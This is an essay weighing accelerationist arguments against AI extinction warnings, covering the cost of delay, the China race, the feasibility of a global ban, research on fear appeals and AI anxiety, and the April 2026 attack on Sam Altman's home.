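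Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng share neither doctrine. LeCun expects language models to stall and wants guardrails built into whatever replaces them, while Ng accepts rules on how people use AI. Verdon told John Greer, a documentary maker who also questioned him during Hsu's interview, that "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works. His position has softened, and he now thinks some central control is necessary in principle.

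The movement's vocabulary has spread more widely than its ideas about physics. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for anyone who wants AI development slowed, and Studio Dirt also records "safetycel", for people who put safety first. The words lump together people who want a permanent ban and people who want a test before release. They also make criticism embarrassing: 404 Media's reviewer of Andreessen's manifesto said they were a big fan of technology but still expected to be called a decel.

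Verdon says openly that the ridicule is tactical. He told Greer that social media rewards violent agreement and violent disagreement, so he invented a character who would take the opposite extreme from the prevailing opinion, whatever his own views were. He called it a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds", fought because policy follows opinion. The admission is awkward because he accuses others of exaggerating for effect. He also has money at stake through his chip company, Extropic, which had raised $14.1 million by the time Turing Church published *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

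His main charge in 2026 is that doomers "hyperstition" doom, meaning they help bring it about by believing in it. His best example is the AI industry, where he says vivid stories about superintelligence showed company founders how valuable a product it would be and supplied them with clever recruits obsessed with it. His account has some support, since fear of badly built AI did help inspire both OpenAI and Anthropic. But if the warnings sped AI up, accelerationists can't also blame them for all the benefits lost to delay.

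### Cures and growth that arrive late

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen expects AI to help cure all diseases and to raise wages by speeding up productivity growth, and he calls its spread "a moral obligation". In the manifesto, he adds that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI would have saved them is "a form of murder".

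He also argues that delay hurts the public more than investors. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep about 2% of the value their technology creates. If AI is typical, nearly all the value lost to delay would have gone to the public.

His historical example is nuclear power. He calls the failure to build it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime and blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers show it is safe. He wrongly says that people invented the principle to stop nuclear power; historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s. But the example still shows that excessive caution can kill many people without anyone noticing. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through dirty air, and few of the victims ever learn what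 killed them.

Andreessen's use of "murder" is another matter, since murder requires an intention to kill. The blog post *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* observes that he does not apply the word to deaths caused by too little oversight. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. The second question is still as strong as it was in 2023, but the first has lost some force because a general slowdown would hold back the same models that scientists now use.

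### What a year's delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that faster AI would have saved a tenth of them. A year's delay would then mean 6 million preventable deaths, equal to about 0.07% of the 8.2 billion people alive.

Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only them, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, a year of extra work would need to remove only about 0.7% of the danger.

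| Chance of extinction without the delay | Share of that risk the delay must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 73% |
| Below 0.07% | It can't break even |

The murder charge still fails under more generous assumptions about AI. Even if AI would have prevented all 60 million deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.7 percentage points to offset them, which is a fourteenth of a 10% risk. Counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for delay, because many of the people who die each year are old, while extinction would also kill children. Counting future generations strengthens it much more.

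Ng's estimate of one chance in 10 million reverses the result, because removing the entire risk would then save 820 lives on average, compared with 6 million lost to the delay. So the argument from delay works only if the risk is close to zero, for the reasons Andreessen and Ng give, or if delay does nothing to reduce it.

Some accelerationists say that delay could raise the total risk. The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025), a podcast episode with Verdon and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, presents AI as adding some dangers to those people already face but removing more. Verdon's favourite example is an asteroid that only an advanced civilisation could deflect. However, asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting during a ten-year delay is about one in 10 million. Pandemics are a much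 stronger reason for haste, though AI could also help someone start one.

### Would China stop?

Accelerationists usually reply that a delay would not reduce the risk, because rivals would carry on. Andreessen calls a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". He says China's rulers see AI as a tool for controlling their population and mean to export it. He proposes applying Ronald Reagan's "We win, they lose" policy on the Soviet Union to China.

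Verdon thinks even a treaty would fail. He told Greer that if America and China agreed to pause, "secretly they wouldn't pause", since the gains from cheating would be too great. He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons for the same reason, arguing that a country can give up some warheads without losing much that its people use, but would lose medicines and growth by giving up AI.

This is a serious objection to a pause by one country. If the United States stopped and China didn't, Americans would suffer the losses from delay and the danger would remain. The objection is weaker against a short slowdown by whoever is ahead, who can use part of that lead to work on safety without losing all of it. A lead also helps only if the winner can control what it has built, since an AI that killed everyone would kill the winner's citizens too.

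Andreessen's own proposals also make a lead hard to keep. He wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", which would let Chinese developers download American open models.

Events in September 2026 gave both sides some support. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Competitors will at least say that they would slow down together. But neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea, and without them nobody can enforce the agreement.

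### Would stopping AI require tyranny?

Andreessen argues that governments could stop AI everywhere only by becoming monstrous, because AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses. He imagines "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers" and agents in black helicopters seizing chips. He says such measures would leave no society to protect.

Hsu and Verdon also argue that a ban on AI would have to be global, because any country that kept building it would overtake the rest. Enforcing the ban would require an authority that could act anywhere, even against someone building AI in a basement. They say whoever ran that authority would control the most powerful technology in existence, and that the position would attract people who want power. Verdon expects the result to resemble *1984* with better software, and says he would rather die than live under it.

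It is doubtful that anyone could build the most advanced models in a basement. Training them takes enormous clusters of specialised chips, as Elon Musk pointed out to Ng, and inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Inspectors have monitored nuclear plants across the world for decades without a world government. Parekh also recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That stopped one company's sales, not research everywhere, but it didn't require military force.

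Andreessen's argument gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. A pause of a few years could rely on inspecting a limited number of large sites. But as methods improve, a given level of ability needs fewer chips, so a permanent ban would have to reach smaller and smaller computers, and might well end up somewhere near the state he describes.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, puts this fear in religious terms. In 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) summarises them as a warning about government overreach and a one-world state. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale quotes Thiel on how such a figure would take power: "you talk about Armageddon nonstop",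 and then offer regulation as the answer. In this account, AI is one such Armageddon, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Theology aside, Thiel argues that frightened people accept rulers they would otherwise refuse, and history has many examples. Fortune (2026), reviewing an essay in which Thiel returned to the theme, remarked that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. Thiel's argument holds whether or not the danger is real, which limits its use against the doomers. An honest official facing a real catastrophe would also talk about it constantly and ask for new powers to prevent it.

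## Do the warnings harm the people who hear them?

The critics also say that extinction warnings harm the people who hear them, whether or not the warnings slow AI down. LeCun and Ng worry most about young people, who they say become discouraged or turn away from a good career. Others fear that the warnings distract from harm AI already does or will drive someone to violence.

### Depressed students and abandoned pensions

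"A small proportion of high school students are actually kind of depressed," LeCun said in a May 2026 interview with Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*), because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He gave no figures, but such a modest claim is believable, since almost any frightening news will depress a few teenagers. However, he combines two fears, and his remark doesn't show which one is responsible. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, adds that even for the warnings about jobs, no research shows the effect on high-school students.

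While still at Meta, LeCun had made a broader claim, arguing that prophecies of doom persuade people that nothing can be done, so they "get depressed and give up". François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, agreed and said he sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Both were reacting to messages from an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes one member who described "months of grief" and another who had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating.

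The distress in those messages seems real, but a critic of the movement selected them, and people who join a campaign against AI are not typical of everyone who hears a warning. They had also joined a group that protests and lobbies, so they had hardly given up. Chollet's point about pensions applies to optimists too. He said that other people had stopped saving because they expected AI to bring "an Eden of abundance", and Andreessen's promises could encourage people to stop saving as easily as a doomer's warnings could.

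As evidence of harm, Ng wrote in his October 2023 letter in The Batch that high-school students on courses designed by Kira Learning were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction, and "they don't want to be a part of that". Kira is in the portfolio of Ng's AI Fund, which gave him access to news from classrooms but also a financial interest in students' enthusiasm for AI. He didn't say how many students felt this way or whether any changed their plans. Refusing to work on something that might kill people is also a moral choice, and it is harmful only if the fear is mistaken.

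Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that predictions such as Hinton's "are hurtful". According to Scribner, Huang said that alarmists should not assume they are doing "a social good", because their talk could put young people off college. But the fear he described was that AI would eliminate their job prospects. Amodei's forecast that AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work could put a student off college even if the student had never heard an extinction warning.

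### What young people say they fear

Many people say they worry about AI when asked, but far fewer seem to dwell on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Among the students surveyed, 60% feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. In various polls, around 60% of the public also fear losing control of AI. But when pollsters ask people to name important problems without prompting, AI ranks below war, climate change and unemployment.

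Unease about AI is growing, though. Angelo reports a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier, and attributes this partly to warnings about entry-level jobs. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that by October 2026 therapists were also hearing more about AI from their clients. Neither finding distinguishes fear of extinction from worry about careers.

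Academic research on "AI anxiety" has the same gap. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* divides this anxiety into four fears: failing to learn to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse and unforeseen social effects, and machines that seem too human. None of these is extinction, so a link between depression and this kind of anxiety would be weak evidence about the effects of extinction warnings. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a 2026 study of engineering and computing students in Jordan, also notes that anxiety does not necessarily lead students to avoid AI.

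LeCun lacks numbers to support his view, and one survey of 300 people doesn't provide them. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 96% of them feared death and 93% felt anxiety about meaninglessness, and it connects these feelings with the rapid advance of AI. But one of the statements put to participants, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", doesn't mention AI. People already feared death before AI existed, and a survey taken only once can't show how much AI added to that fear.

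Lonely or anxious people may also be more likely to believe the warnings in the first place. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American study in which most people rejected extremely negative views of AI, and those who were less lonely and less neurotic tended to be more optimistic about its effects. So even if believers in AI doom turned out to be unusually depressed, the warnings might not be the cause. To find out, researchers would have to show an extinction warning to some teenagers and not to others, then follow their moods for months.

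### When fear makes people act

Psychologists call a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people a fear appeal. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential theory of why only some fear appeals work. People first judge whether the threat is serious and could reach them, and if they think not, they ignore it. If they do feel threatened, they ask whether anything would help and whether they could do it. Those who think so try to reduce the danger, while the others try to reduce their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the person who raised it.

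LeCun's account of helplessness matches that last reaction, which might be common with AI. Most research on fear appeals concerns health, where a frightened smoker can quit. People have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence. They can vote, protest or choose a different career, but each of these does little unless many others join in.

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment, done for an Oxford master's degree, that tested some of this on 1,200 Americans. (X-risk is short for existential risk, meaning extinction or a disaster of similar scale.) Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic AI: one was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as a comparison.

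The frightening article raised the share of people who rated the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and it increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. That support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The hopeful article also made readers more confident that regulation would work, which fits Witte's theory. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were both more inclined than the comparison group to look up the subject and talk about it.

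So fear did not make these readers turn away, at least not immediately. But the experiment measured their intentions after a single article and did not check whether anyone slept badly a month later. Johanna also advises caution about the results because many things were tested without firm predictions.

A longer and more personal warning can change minds further. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median respondent put the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates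 and nobody raised theirs. The audience chose to attend, and the survey did not measure distress. Still, the people most likely to change their estimates were those least able to check what they heard, which should trouble anyone who gives such talks.

Most of the public is harder to frighten. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which message in each set would most and least motivate them to sign a petition or contact a politician. Of the six themes covered by the 18 messages, jobs ranked first and extinction last. The researchers want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to hope that extinction messages would fail. They think people push away reminders of death, which is similar to LeCun's point about giving up. Their test can't distinguish people who avoided the message out of fear from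 people who didn't believe it.

Focus groups run by the research company Engagious in July and August 2026 suggest that disbelief matters more. The company wanted messages that would build support for AI safety rules among conservatives and liberals. In the first round it cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round it described the Hugging Face break-in instead. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), catastrophe then stopped looking like "implausible cases of fearmongering", and many participants were horrified.

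Participants were horrified but not paralysed, and they went on to discuss which rules they would accept. But the first round had already shown that they supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners who only want those measures may not need to frighten people about extinction.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics of the AI industry also call the warnings harmful. Gary Marcus and several writers on the left complain that talk of extinction distracts from what AI is doing now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls such talk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds it suspicious that AI executives urged a slowdown in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in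 classrooms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract individuals from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'," Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

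This is the best evidence on any harm that critics attribute to the warnings, and it counts against the simplest form of the distraction claim. It does not address Lennard's complaint, which is about powerful people more than newspaper readers. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so either could neglect present harms even while the public worried about both those harms and extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

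Another version of the claim is that extinction talk creates hype, the hype brings in investment, and the investment crowds out concern about harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. More investment doesn't necessarily mean less attention to present harms, because those harms can embarrass a company and damage its brand.

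Internet searches also show little sign that fear of extinction has crowded out other worries. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through more than two years of prominent extinction warnings, until the press reported in late August 2025 on a harm that had already happened, suicides linked to chatbots.

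### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Andreessen argued in 2023 that the doomers' reasoning could end in violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home and started a small fire on a metal gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had struck the building's glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

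The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Prosecutors say the document advocated killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses. It also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). He faces federal charges and a state charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports.

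If the complaint is accurate, he gave fear of extinction as his reason, but that does not make it the whole cause. People with psychosis can fixate on whatever frightening idea is at hand, and very many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone. But people who broadcast an alarming message to millions can expect a few unstable listeners, and they have some responsibility for how they word it.

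He had spent time on the forums of groups that oppose AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages on the group's public forum in about two years, but had never held a role or attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes one of his later posts: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when told it would, according to KRDO.

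Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a man associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said it had alerted security staff at the major AI companies, although it knew of no specific threat, and PauseAI US condemned threats of violence, according to statements collected in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make such attacks less likely, because frightened people who find no lawful outlet may act alone. The argument serves PauseAI's interests, but it is also consistent with Witte's theory that frightened people need something useful to do. The Altman case is inconclusive. The suspect had found two groups committed to non-violence and, if the charges are true, neither changed his mind, but nobody can count the attacks that such groups have prevented.

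### When people are owed a frightening warning

The main reply to these complaints is that people can deserve to hear a true warning even if it frightens them. A doctor who finds a tumour doesn't hide it to spare the patient distress, because the patient may want treatment or time to prepare. The duty to warn is stronger when the speaker helps to cause the danger, as Coxon believed he had. But the doctor would be wrong to call a harmless lump cancer, or to present a one-in-ten chance of cancer as a diagnosis.

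Whether the warnings do more good than harm depends heavily on how much they reduce the chance of extinction. For a rough calculation, suppose pessimistically that Coxon's posts left 1% of their 100 million readers depressed for a year. Health researchers treat a year of moderate depression as a loss of about 0.4 years of healthy life, so the loss would be 400,000 healthy years. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of the 8.2 billion people alive, a total of 328 billion years. The posts would then do more good than harm if they cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800,000.

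Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% can conclude that the posts did more good than harm if they removed even a tiny fraction of the danger, but anyone who accepts Ng's one in 10 million must conclude the opposite even if they removed all of it. The harm to listeners therefore can't settle the argument, because each side's view of that harm follows from its view of the danger.

The calculation also assumes that a warning reduces the danger. One that only convinces people they are doomed harms them without making anyone safer. LeCun himself accepts this distinction. He told his followers that causing fear is no reason to dismiss a risk, and that fear can focus energy on finding solutions. On that view, anyone who warns a room of teenagers about extinction should also tell them how uncertain the odds are and what they could do about the danger.
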